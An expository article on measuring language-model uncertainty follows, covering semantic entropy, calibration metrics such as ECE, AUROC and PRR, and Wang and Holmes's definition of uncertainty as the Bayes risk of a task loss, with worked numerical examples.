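# Measuring a language model's uncertainty by expected task loss, and whether that measure is calibrated

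## What a language model's confidence could mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nothing in this process checks whether the finished sentence is true, and false answers are as fluent as true ones. Researchers in uncertainty quantification therefore try to give each answer a number that indicates how far a reader can rely on it. For a model that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, they can use the probability of the chosen class. Free text has no such list. The same answer can be worded in countless ways, and a translation or summary can be partly good.

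Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, proposed a general way around this problem. They define a model's uncertainty as the expected loss of its best response, calculated from the model's own probabilities, with a loss chosen to suit the task. Understanding what this definition adds requires knowing the older ways of getting a confidence from a model and the two standards by which researchers judge any confidence, calibration and ranking.

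### One question, ten answers

Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and that the model draws each response afresh.

| Response | Times |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 3 |
| "Canberra" | 2 |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 1 |
| "Australia's capital is Canberra" | 1 |
| "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" | 1 |

The most common response by exact wording is "Sydney", which is wrong. Seven responses name Canberra, but they use five different wordings, none more than twice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, because wordings of the same answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability when the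 researchers replace "USA" with "U.S. of A."

Long wordings are at a further disadvantage. The probability of a whole string $y$, given the prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, although no single step was in much doubt.

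Adding the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer removes this part of the problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the sum with the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, then the answer Paris has probability 0.9. The same sum gives Canberra about 0.7. But this 0.7 still describes only what the model writes. It is a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right only if, over many questions where the responses split seven to three, the majority answer is right about 70% of the time. A model trained on text that repeated a common mistake could write "Sydney" ten times out of ten.

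### Where the number can come from

The product above is the sequence likelihood, which can be calculated from the probabilities the model already computes when it generates a response. Researchers often take its $T$-th root, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, to compare responses of different lengths. Kuhn and colleagues point out that researchers who do this assume that longer responses are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes plainly false.

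Answer agreement is the share of sampled responses that give the same answer, 0.7 for Canberra in the example. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call the share for the most common answer semantic confidence. They draw 50 responses per question and, where the wording varies, have a second language model reduce each response to a short standard answer before counting. If the true share is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 with ten samples and about 0.06 with fifty.

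Semantic entropy starts from the same groups but measures how widely the responses spread over all of them. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced it, put two responses in one group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes that judgement, and it agreed with human labels on 92.7% of the pairs the researchers checked for one set of trivia questions. With $p(c \mid x)$ as the total probability of meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

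$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

For the ten Australian responses, with observed shares as the probabilities and natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is 0.61. The entropy over exact strings is 1.70, and most of the difference comes from variation in phrasing. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so a value of 0.61 can't be compared directly with a rate of correct answers. It is also calculated for the question as a whole, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same value. That value depends on how the responses are grouped. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a case in which some responses dated a television launch to 1 October 1998 and others just to 1998. Their method put these in separate groups and so indicated uncertainty where most readers would have seen agreement.

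One can also ask a model for its stated confidence, a probability of being right that it writes alongside its answer, such as "90%". This takes little computation, but the stated probabilities tend to cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses to mathematics problems from three models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers also came with high confidence.

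P(True) also asks the model about its own answer, but takes the reply from the token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to state a number. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of the option "True". In a variant, they first show the model several of its other sampled answers, presented as brainstormed ideas, which helped most on questions with short answers.

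What a user can compute depends on access, since many commercial services return text and no token probabilities.

| Source | Responses needed | Token probabilities | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | one | yes | nothing |
| Answer agreement | many | no | a test for "same answer" |
| Semantic entropy | many | yes, except in a version that counts responses | a test for "same meaning" |
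| Stated confidence | one | no | a request for a number |
| P(True) | one | yes | a second prompt |

Two settings change these numbers even when the question stays the same. One is whether the model has been instruction-tuned. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. Most then train it further to follow instructions, using example answers and often rewards for responses that people or automatic checks approve. This tuning can shift probability towards the responses that earned the most reward, so ten samples from the tuned model may agree more than ten from its base model without being right more often.

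The other setting is the sampling temperature $\tau$, which raises each token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 1, the samples follow the model's unaltered probabilities. For one-token answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 yields 0.84 and 0.16, while 2.5 yields 0.58 and 0.42. The experimenter's choice of temperature therefore partly determines how often samples agree. Kadavath and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated on three evaluations, and largely corrected them by setting the temperature to 2.5.

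### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if, among the answers that receive confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every value } c \text{ that occurs}.$$

Calibration is a property of a score over a collection of questions, not of a single answer. A score that is calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on arithmetic.

To check it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots the second against the first. Points on the diagonal mean calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

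$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. For example, if 40 of 50 answers with confidence 0.9 are right, and 30 of 50 answers with confidence 0.6 are right, the gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

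Binning is a weakness of ECE. Wide bins can hide calibration errors because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, while very narrow bins leave too few answers in each to estimate a rate. Papers also use different bins, which makes their ECEs hard to compare. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width. Some researchers now prefer smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a moving average over nearby confidence values. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) explains that the width of that average is set from the data. Nakkiran and colleagues use a version of smooth ECE.

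### Ranking

A confidence score can also be useful just by ranking doubtful answers below more reliable ones. The usual measure of this ranking for right-or-wrong answers is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half, as in the formula in *PropUQ-MAS* (2026). An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and an uninformative score gets 0.5.

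The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much a user gains by discarding the most uncertain answers. One discards answers starting with the most uncertain, records the average quality of the remaining answers at each step, and takes the area $A$ under the resulting curve. Two reference curves set the scale, one from discarding answers at random and the other from discarding the worst answers first, as an "oracle" that knows each answer's quality would.

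$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{uncertainty}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) uses the ratio for translation and speech recognition. A ratio of 1 means the score ranks outputs in the best possible order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative ratio means the score is higher for good outputs than for bad ones, so discarding at random would work better. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) computes the curve only until half the answers are rejected, because few users would reject more than that and because heavy rejection can inflate the result.

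An example with ten answers, six of them right, shows how the PRR behaves. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 0.6 on average. The oracle rejects the four wrong answers first, which raises accuracy from 0.6 to 1. If a score orders the answers correctly except that it ranks one right answer as the most uncertain, its AUROC is 0.83. Its PRR is only 0.57, with five rejections allowed and the area under each curve approximated by the average of its six points. A mistake this early in the ranking lowers the PRR a lot because the right answer stays rejected at every later point on the curve.

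### Right numbers and right order

If the same ten answers, six of them right, all get a confidence of 0.6, confidence matches accuracy exactly and the ECE is 0. But identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the PRR, with ties broken at random, is 0 on average. If the right answers instead get 0.25 and the wrong ones 0.15, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and AUROC and PRR are both 1. The ECE, however, rises to 0.51, because the answers with confidence 0.25 are always right and those with 0.15 never are.

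Rescaling the confidence values can repair only one of these two failures. Given some answers already marked right or wrong, anyone can fit a strictly increasing curve that maps 0.25 to nearly 1 and 0.15 to nearly 0. Such a curve changes the values but keeps their order, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* relies on this fact for its guarantees. No such curve can help the constant score, because every answer has the same value and would still have the same value after rescaling.

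Real scores fall between these extremes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a mild version of this contrast. Stated confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy, but agreement between samples better separated right answers from wrong ones.

A confidence score can do well on both standards and still mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. It then tested a score equal to each question's true chance of a right answer, regardless of which answer the model had given. This score reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A high AUROC over a mixed set of questions may therefore show only that a score separates hard questions from easy ones. Such a score may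 not help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney".

Which standard matters depends on the use. An editor with time to check one answer in ten needs only the order of the confidence values. Someone deciding whether to pay for a check needs the values themselves to be calibrated. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a check that would catch it, the check is worth paying for whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1, and an uncalibrated estimate can't reliably show whether it does.

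ECE and AUROC both require every answer to be marked right or wrong. PRR can also use grades, such as a score for a translation, as the quality it averages. But PRR measures only how well confidence ranks the answers, so it cannot show whether a model's own estimate of how good its translation will be is too high or too low. Checking that requires a confidence on the same scale as the grade. Wang and Holmes get one from the Bayes risk, which is the smallest expected loss of any candidate response under the model's own probabilities.

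## Uncertainty as the loss a model expects from its best response

Suppose we sample ten fresh responses to the question about Australia's capital and get Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The user only wants the right city, so a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. If we treat the shares as probabilities, the expected loss is 0.3 for "Canberra", 0.8 for "Sydney" and 0.9 for "Melbourne". "Canberra" is the best choice, and its expected loss of 0.3 is the Bayes risk.

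### From a similarity to a Bayes risk

Wang and Holmes start from a similarity $S(y', y)$, a number for how well the response $y'$ would serve the user if $y$ were a correct response. For a trivia question it might be 1 when both give the same answer and 0 otherwise. For a translation it might be a score for how many short strings of characters the two texts share. Wang and Holmes treat this similarity as the user's utility, so its negative is the loss:

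$$r(y', y) = -S(y', y).$$

Adding a constant to the loss, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which response is best, but it does change the size of the uncertainty, so comparing two prompts requires the same scale for both. If the similarity $S$ is between 0 and 1, a convenient loss is $r = 1 - S$, which also runs from 0 to 1.

The system chooses from a candidate set $\mathcal{C}_x$, the responses that it could return to the prompt $x$. In principle this set could contain every possible text, but in practice it is usually a handful of responses sampled from the model. The expected loss of a candidate is its average loss over all the responses the model might produce, weighted by their probabilities:

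$$L_x(y') = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, r(y', y).$$

The minimum-Bayes-risk response $\hat{y}_x$ is the candidate with the smallest expected loss, and the Bayes risk $R(x)$ is that loss:

$$\hat{y}_x = \arg\min_{y' \in \mathcal{C}_x} L_x(y'), \qquad R(x) = \min_{y' \in \mathcal{C}_x} L_x(y').$$

In the loss, $y'$ is a response the system could give the user, and $y$ stands in for the unknown correct response. The model's probabilities apply only to $y$, so the candidates $y'$ could come from another model or from a human translator.

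A smaller candidate set can raise the Bayes risk. Suppose a model dates a building to 1900 in half its responses and to 1910 in the other half, and the loss is the squared error in years. If the system may return any year, the best response is 1905, with an expected loss of 25. The lowest expected loss rises to 50 if the system may return only a year that the model has produced. Wang and Holmes relate such limits on the candidate set to a theory of "usable information", which is information that a predictor with limited computation can use.

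### Estimating it from samples

No one can sum over every possible text, so the average has to come from samples. With $n$ candidates $y'_1, \ldots, y'_n$ and $m$ further responses $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ from the model, the estimate is

$$\hat{R}(x) = \min_{i}\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} r(y'_i, y_j).$$

This needs only text, so it works with services that don't provide token probabilities. In their translation experiments, Wang and Holmes drew 16 responses per sentence, used eight as candidates, and compared each candidate with the other eight to get its average loss, which takes 64 comparisons. Daheim and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of samples. This matters a good deal when each comparison requires a call to another language model, but little when the loss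 only counts shared characters.

The estimate also tends to be too low, because it uses the loss of whichever candidate happens to do best on the sampled responses. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, so the true Bayes risk is 0.5. Eight responses usually don't split four to four, and the answer that is ahead then looks better than it is. The estimate averages about 0.36 with eight responses and is still only about 0.44 with fifty.

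Some systems don't look for the best response at all. They draw one response at random and return it, a procedure that statisticians call the Gibbs predictor. The candidate set then has a single member, and the matching uncertainty is the expected loss of that response. In the Australian example, this is 0.3 if the system happens to draw Canberra, 0.8 if it draws Sydney and 0.9 if it draws Melbourne. The average over the draw is

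$$G(x) = \sum_{y'} \sum_{y} p(y' \mid x)\, p(y \mid x)\, r(y', y) = 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.46.$$

If the candidate set contains everything the model might say, $G$ can't be smaller than the Bayes risk, because an average can't be smaller than a minimum. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, $G$ is at most twice the Bayes risk, because the loss between two random responses is at most the sum of their losses against the best response.

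The figure of 0.46 comes from treating the ten shares as the model's exact probabilities. An estimate of $G$ from ten responses should leave out each response's comparison with itself, which always counts as agreement. Of the 90 remaining ordered pairs, 46 disagree, so the estimate is 0.51. Wang and Holmes used the random-response version in their question-answering experiments, with ten samples per question.

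### Variance, entropy and the top probability

Several older measures of uncertainty are Bayes risks. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) write the definition more generally, for someone who chooses an action $a$ without knowing a quantity $z$. The action doesn't have to be the same kind of thing as $z$.

| Action | Loss | Best action | Bayes risk |
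|---|---|---|---|
| a number $a$ | $(a - z)^2$ | the mean | the variance |
| a probability distribution $q$ | $-\log q(z)$ | the belief $p$ itself | the entropy |
| one answer $a$ from a list | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | the most probable answer | one minus the top probability |

For squared loss, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - z)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(z) + \big(a - \mathbb{E}[z]\big)^2.$$

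Choosing the mean removes the second part and leaves the variance, which is the 25 of the building example.

For log loss, the action is a whole distribution, and the penalty is large when that distribution gave a low probability to what turned out to be true. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(z)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ is zero if $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Reporting one's actual belief is therefore best, and the entropy is what remains. Wang and Holmes mention this case too, but their formula lacks the minus sign, and without it the smallest loss would go to distributions that gave the truth almost no probability.

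Under 0–1 loss, answer $a$ has expected loss $1 - p(a)$, so the most probable answer has the smallest expected loss. If answers are compared as exact strings, the model's uncertainty is one minus the sequence likelihood of the most probable string. If responses are grouped by meaning, it is one minus the largest group's share. Using log loss on the same groups gives semantic entropy.

The semantic entropy in the Australian example is 0.80 nats, the unit for entropies computed with natural logarithms. This is the expected loss when the task is to assign a probability to each city, while the Bayes risk of 0.3 is the expected loss when the task is to name one city. The two measures can rank two questions differently by uncertainty, so they differ in more than their units.

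| Answer probabilities | Bayes risk, 0–1 loss | Expected loss of a random response | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

The leading answer is more likely to be wrong on the question with two answers, but the entropy is higher on the question with four. The two questions are equally risky for a system that returns a random response.

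### The idea in decision theory

This measure builds on earlier decision theory. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes a decision in terms of states of the world, acts and consequences. In one example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

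Savage gives no numbers, but suppose that each wasted egg is a loss of 1, washing the saucer is a loss of 0.2, and the egg has a 0.1 chance of being rotten. Using the bowl has an expected loss of 0.5, because a rotten egg would ruin the five already there. The expected loss is 0.9 for throwing the egg away and 0.2 for using the saucer. The Bayes risk is therefore 0.2, and it would be 0.5 for a cook without a saucer. The cook is equally unsure about the egg in both cases, but expects to lose less with a saucer.

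Savage defines an act by its consequences in every state, so two acts with the same consequences count as one. Similarly, under a task loss, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one act if they have the same loss whatever the correct response is. This doesn't require a general rule for when two sentences mean the same thing. Wang and Holmes describe the list of a response's similarities to all the candidates as its "task-specific semantics".

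Savage argued that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility under their own probabilities. Morris DeGroot used the smallest expected loss as a measure of uncertainty in a 1962 paper on sequential experiments. Wang and Holmes call their measure a generalised entropy in DeGroot's sense, and acknowledge that the reasoning is not new outside language modelling.

Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general case for measuring uncertainty this way. If someone can specify the loss from a wrong decision, that loss determines which measure of uncertainty to use. Without it, the choice among the many measures that machine-learning researchers have proposed, often under the same name, can look arbitrary. Two people who specify different losses may need different measures for the same predictions, and neither would be mistaken.

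### Ten justifications for one answer

Wang and Holmes motivate their definition with a case where grouping responses by meaning fails. A model is certain of an answer and has many facts available that each prove it, but it gives different facts each time. Two responses might both answer Canberra, but one mentions Parliament House and the other mentions the city's founding in 1913 as the seat of government, so neither response implies the other.

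Ten such responses form ten groups, each with a share of 0.1, so the semantic entropy is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. This is the highest value possible for ten responses, and ten responses that each named a different city would have the same entropy. If the loss depends only on the city, every response has a loss of 0 against every other, so the Bayes risk is 0.

The contrast may be smaller in practice. Kuhn and colleagues judge implication in the context of the question, and a lenient judge might group all ten responses together, which would bring the entropy down to 0. Reducing each response to a short answer before counting, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, would have the same effect. But both approaches do this by ignoring the supporting facts, which amounts to using a loss on the answer alone.

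A Bayes risk of 0 suits only a user who doesn't care about the facts. If half of the similarity depends on naming the same city and half on citing the same fact, each response has a loss of 0.5 against each of the others. This may be too harsh, since every fact is true and any of them would have been acceptable. In other tasks, equivalence of meaning is the wrong standard. Wang and Holmes give the example of style transfer, where the model has to rewrite a text in another style and fails if it keeps the meaning but misses the style.

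### Why expected loss should count as uncertainty

The argument of Wang and Holmes has three premises:

1. A similarity between responses can express what the user wants.
2. In the absence of further evidence, the model's predictive distribution is the best available belief about the correct response.
3. The system returns the response with the smallest expected loss under that distribution.

If all three premises hold, the Bayes risk is the loss the user should expect from the response they receive. Earlier researchers combined the similarities between samples in many ways and compared the results by experiment. The premises leave only one way to combine them, because they fix the loss, the probabilities and the response.

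### What a similarity can leave out

Daheim and Gurevych argue that a utility comparing two texts is often hard to define. They study peer review and tutoring, where competent people disagree. Two reviewers may raise different objections to the same paper, or contradict each other, so it is unclear how similar two good reviews should be. Daheim and Gurevych also warn that the chosen response is optimal only for the utility used to choose it. A translation that scores best on an automatic measure may not be the one readers prefer.

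Their alternative is to average over a different unknown. For a review, the unknown $\omega$ is the score that the paper should get. The utility $u(y', \omega)$ reflects how good a draft review is and how well it fits that score, and the system picks the draft that maximises

$$\sum_{\omega} p(\omega \mid x)\, u(y', \omega).$$

With five possible scores, each draft needs five ratings and no comparison with other drafts. This drops the similarity between texts but keeps the expected utility. The general form used by Bickford Smith and colleagues allows this, because the action and the unknown can be of different kinds. The objection is a good reason not to require similarity for every task, but it is not a reason to reject the Bayes risk.

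Someone still has to decide which differences matter. Savage thought that people can solve decision problems only by confining themselves to a "small world" that leaves out most distinctions, but he could give no general rule for choosing one. In their question-answering experiments, Wang and Holmes leave part of this decision to another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which rates how consistent two answers are. They report that its ratings matched human perception, but any errors in the ratings also make the measured uncertainty wrong.

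### Samples as a belief

A model's probabilities describe what it is likely to write, which may differ from what is likely to be true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) raises this problem for instruction-tuned models. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model has to predict the next toss. The model would be right 52% of the time if it predicted heads in 60% of its responses, and 60% of the time if it always predicted heads. A model trained for accuracy should therefore always predict heads. Its samples then all agree, so the Bayes risk computed from them is 0, although 40% of its predictions will be wrong.

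Rewards push a tuned model toward putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response, because that makes the reward largest, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. When researchers find that a tuned model's probabilities exceed its accuracy, they usually call this a calibration failure. Wagner and Abend call that label a "category error", because the two were never supposed to match. They would rather have the model state its probabilities in its answer, though they concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

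In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the philosophers Keeling and Street (2024) raise a related doubt about whether the frequencies of a model's repeated answers reveal its credences, or degrees of belief. These frequencies depend on the temperature and on settings such as top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$. A threshold close to 0 makes almost any model's answers consistent. Keeling and Street suggest setting both the temperature and the threshold to 1 to avoid such distortion, but they find no positive account of why the frequencies should then match credences.

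*Are language models rational?* (2024) considers a measure of credence much like P(True), with "yes" in place of "True". Keeling and Street object to measures of this kind because replies such as "probably" also express a degree of belief, and because rewording the question changes the probabilities.

Wang and Holmes can answer the philosophical doubt about whether a language model has beliefs, since their definition doesn't require it to have any. The user adopts the model's predictive distribution as their own belief because they have no better one. Wang and Holmes cite research suggesting that capable models approximate Bayesian inference, but add that a model could still be the best one available even if it doesn't.

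This doesn't answer the coin example. Anyone who knows that tuning has made a model's samples agree too much has further evidence, so the premise is false for that model. A user who knows how the coin behaves should use 0.6 instead of the model's 1, which gives a Bayes risk of 0.4. Whether the samples are good enough to use therefore has to be tested for each model and task. Wang and Holmes accept that other heuristics may work better when a model is badly miscalibrated. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further, arguing that uncertainty computed from a model alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, because the best action under mistaken beliefs can still be a bad one.

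### Systems that return something else

A system turns probabilities into text by following rules that *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) calls its decoding strategy. Deployed systems often decode greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, and the resulting text may not have the smallest expected loss. If the probability of Canberra is spread over many wordings, greedy decoding may well produce "Sydney". That response has an expected loss of 0.8, so a reported uncertainty of 0.3 would be badly misleading.

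As with a random response, the remedy is to put only the returned response in the candidate set and report its expected loss. Wang and Holmes insist that the uncertainty measure match the way the system picks its response. Without this match, the measure errs towards overconfidence, because no candidate has an expected loss below the Bayes risk.

Some systems do satisfy the premise. A majority vote over sampled answers, for example, minimises expected 0–1 loss. In Wang and Holmes's translation experiments, minimum-Bayes-risk responses did better than random responses every time.

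### Average loss or worst case

Minimising average loss is also open to question. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that Savage's case for expected utility relies on assumptions about people's preferences that experiments had refuted. If so, a person can be rational without minimising average loss, and a cautious user might prefer to guard against the worst case.

For reviews and tutoring, Daheim and Gurevych narrowed the possible scores or teaching strategies to a plausible set, then chose the response with the highest worst-case utility within that set. This could make the responses worse by favouring generic text, while averaging tended to do better. For example, suppose that a detailed review has a utility of 1 if the paper deserves a score of 4 and 0 if it deserves a 2, while a vague review has a utility of 0.6 either way. If the chance of a 4 is 90%, the detailed review has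 an expected utility of 0.9, but the worst-case rule still picks the vague one as long as a score of 2 remains in the plausible set.

An average loss can still reflect a user's concern about rare disasters, because the user chooses how large a loss to assign them. Someone translating medical leaflets can assign a wrong dose a hundred times the loss of a clumsy phrase. A 1% chance of a wrong dose then adds as much to the expected loss as a clumsy phrase that is certain to appear.

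## How the choice of task loss changes the uncertainty

Language models answer in text, but the person asking often needs something simpler, such as a name, a list or a rating. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each sampled response into the form the task needs before comparing responses. In that form, a short formula often gives both the best response and its Bayes risk.

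### From text to a task structure

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a task structure, which is the collection of all answers that could matter to the user. For an essay grade it might be the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and for a question with several right answers it might be all possible sets of names.
2. Sample responses and map each one to an element of the structure. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" both map to Canberra. The share of responses that map to an element $\ell$ is an estimate of its probability $p(\ell \mid x)$.
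3. Choose a distance $d(\ell', \ell)$ between elements, which serves as the loss.
4. Find the element with the smallest average distance from the mapped responses. That average is the Bayes risk.

The search covers the whole structure, so the best response may be one the model never gave. Suppose three sampled responses to a question about oceans map to {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Atlantic, Indian} and {Pacific, Indian}, and the distance is the number of names that appear in one set but not the other. Each of these sets has an average distance of 1.33 from the three samples, while the set of all three oceans has an average distance of 1.

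Working in the structure can also make it unnecessary to compare pairs of texts, because a single pass through the samples is enough for many structures.

### Five answers about oceans

Tomov and colleagues use the question of which oceans border the United States as an example. Suppose two of five responses map to the set {Pacific, Atlantic}, one to {Pacific}, one to {Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic} and one to {Pacific, Arctic}.

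The number of names in one set but not the other is called the Hamming distance. It adds up over names, so we can decide on each name separately. If a share $p_k$ of the responses include name $k$, leaving it out has an expected loss of $p_k$ and including it has an expected loss of $1 - p_k$. The best set therefore contains every name that at least half the responses include, and its Bayes risk is

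$$R(x) = \sum_{k} \min(p_k,\, 1 - p_k).$$

| Ocean | Share of responses | In the best set? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 1.0 | yes | 0 |
| Atlantic | 0.6 | yes | 0.4 |
| Arctic | 0.4 | no | 0.4 |

The best set is {Pacific, Atlantic}, with a Bayes risk of 0.8. If only a completely correct list is useful, the loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 otherwise. The best set is still {Pacific, Atlantic}, but the Bayes risk is now 0.6, because three of the five responses don't match it exactly.

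A third possible loss is one minus the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of returned names that are correct, and recall, the share of correct names that the system returns. {Pacific, Atlantic} also minimises the expected value of this loss, with a Bayes risk of 0.21.

The choice of loss can also change which of two questions is more uncertain. Suppose three of five responses to a second question name a single country, and the other two both list the same three other countries. The single country is the best answer under either loss. Its Bayes risk under exact match is 0.4, lower than the 0.6 for the oceans question. Under Hamming distance it is 1.6, twice the 0.8 for the oceans question, because the two answers differ on four countries. The Hamming comparison is more relevant for a user who can make use of a partly correct list.

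### When the best answer is no answer

Now suppose three responses to the ocean question map to {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}. Each name appears in only a third of the responses, so the best set under Hamming distance is empty, even though every response named an ocean. Tomov and colleagues describe the empty set as a way for the model to abstain when it is too uncertain. But whether the model abstains depends on the loss, as the expected losses of the possible answers show.

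| Returned answer | Hamming distance | Exact match | One minus F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ocean | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| one of the three | 1.33 | **0.67** | 0.67 |
| two of the three | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| all three | 2.00 | 1.00 | **0.50** |

For the same three responses, the best answer lists no oceans under Hamming distance, any one ocean under exact match, and all three under F1. Hamming distance favours an empty list because it penalises a wrong name as much as a missing one. If a missing name were three times as bad as a wrong one, the probability needed to include a name would fall from one half to one quarter, and the best answer would list all three oceans, as it does under F1.

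An empty set is also an ambiguous way to abstain, since it could mean either "none" or "I don't know". *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a score with a separate option to abstain. The user sets a risk tolerance, and the system answers only if its probability reaches the matching threshold.

Such a rule works badly if the probabilities are wrong. On difficult factual questions, all four models in the study scored below zero when the system used their raw probabilities, so never answering would have been better. Correcting the probabilities using questions with known answers led three of the four models to abstain on every question. The one-half threshold for sets has the same weakness. For one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, a similar correction reduced the average Hamming distance to the true set from 0.60 to 0.51.

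### Graphs, embeddings and probability vectors

Tomov and colleagues derive formulas for five structures.

| Structure | Distance | Best response | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 0 if the same, 1 if not | the most common label | one minus its share |
| Set | Hamming distance | items in at least half the responses | $\sum_k \min(p_k, 1 - p_k)$ |
| Knowledge graph | Hamming distance over relations | relations in at least half the responses | the same sum over relations |
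| Text embedding | one minus the cosine | the mean vector, rescaled to length 1 | one minus the length of the mean vector |
| Probability vector | Kullback–Leibler divergence | the mean vector | entropy of the mean, minus the mean entropy |

A knowledge graph is a set of relations between things, such as "Paris – is capital of – France", so the formula for sets applies unchanged. Mapping a summary to a graph keeps the stated facts and drops the wording. If 12 of 20 sampled summaries mention a resignation and 5 mention its date, the best graph contains the resignation but not the date.

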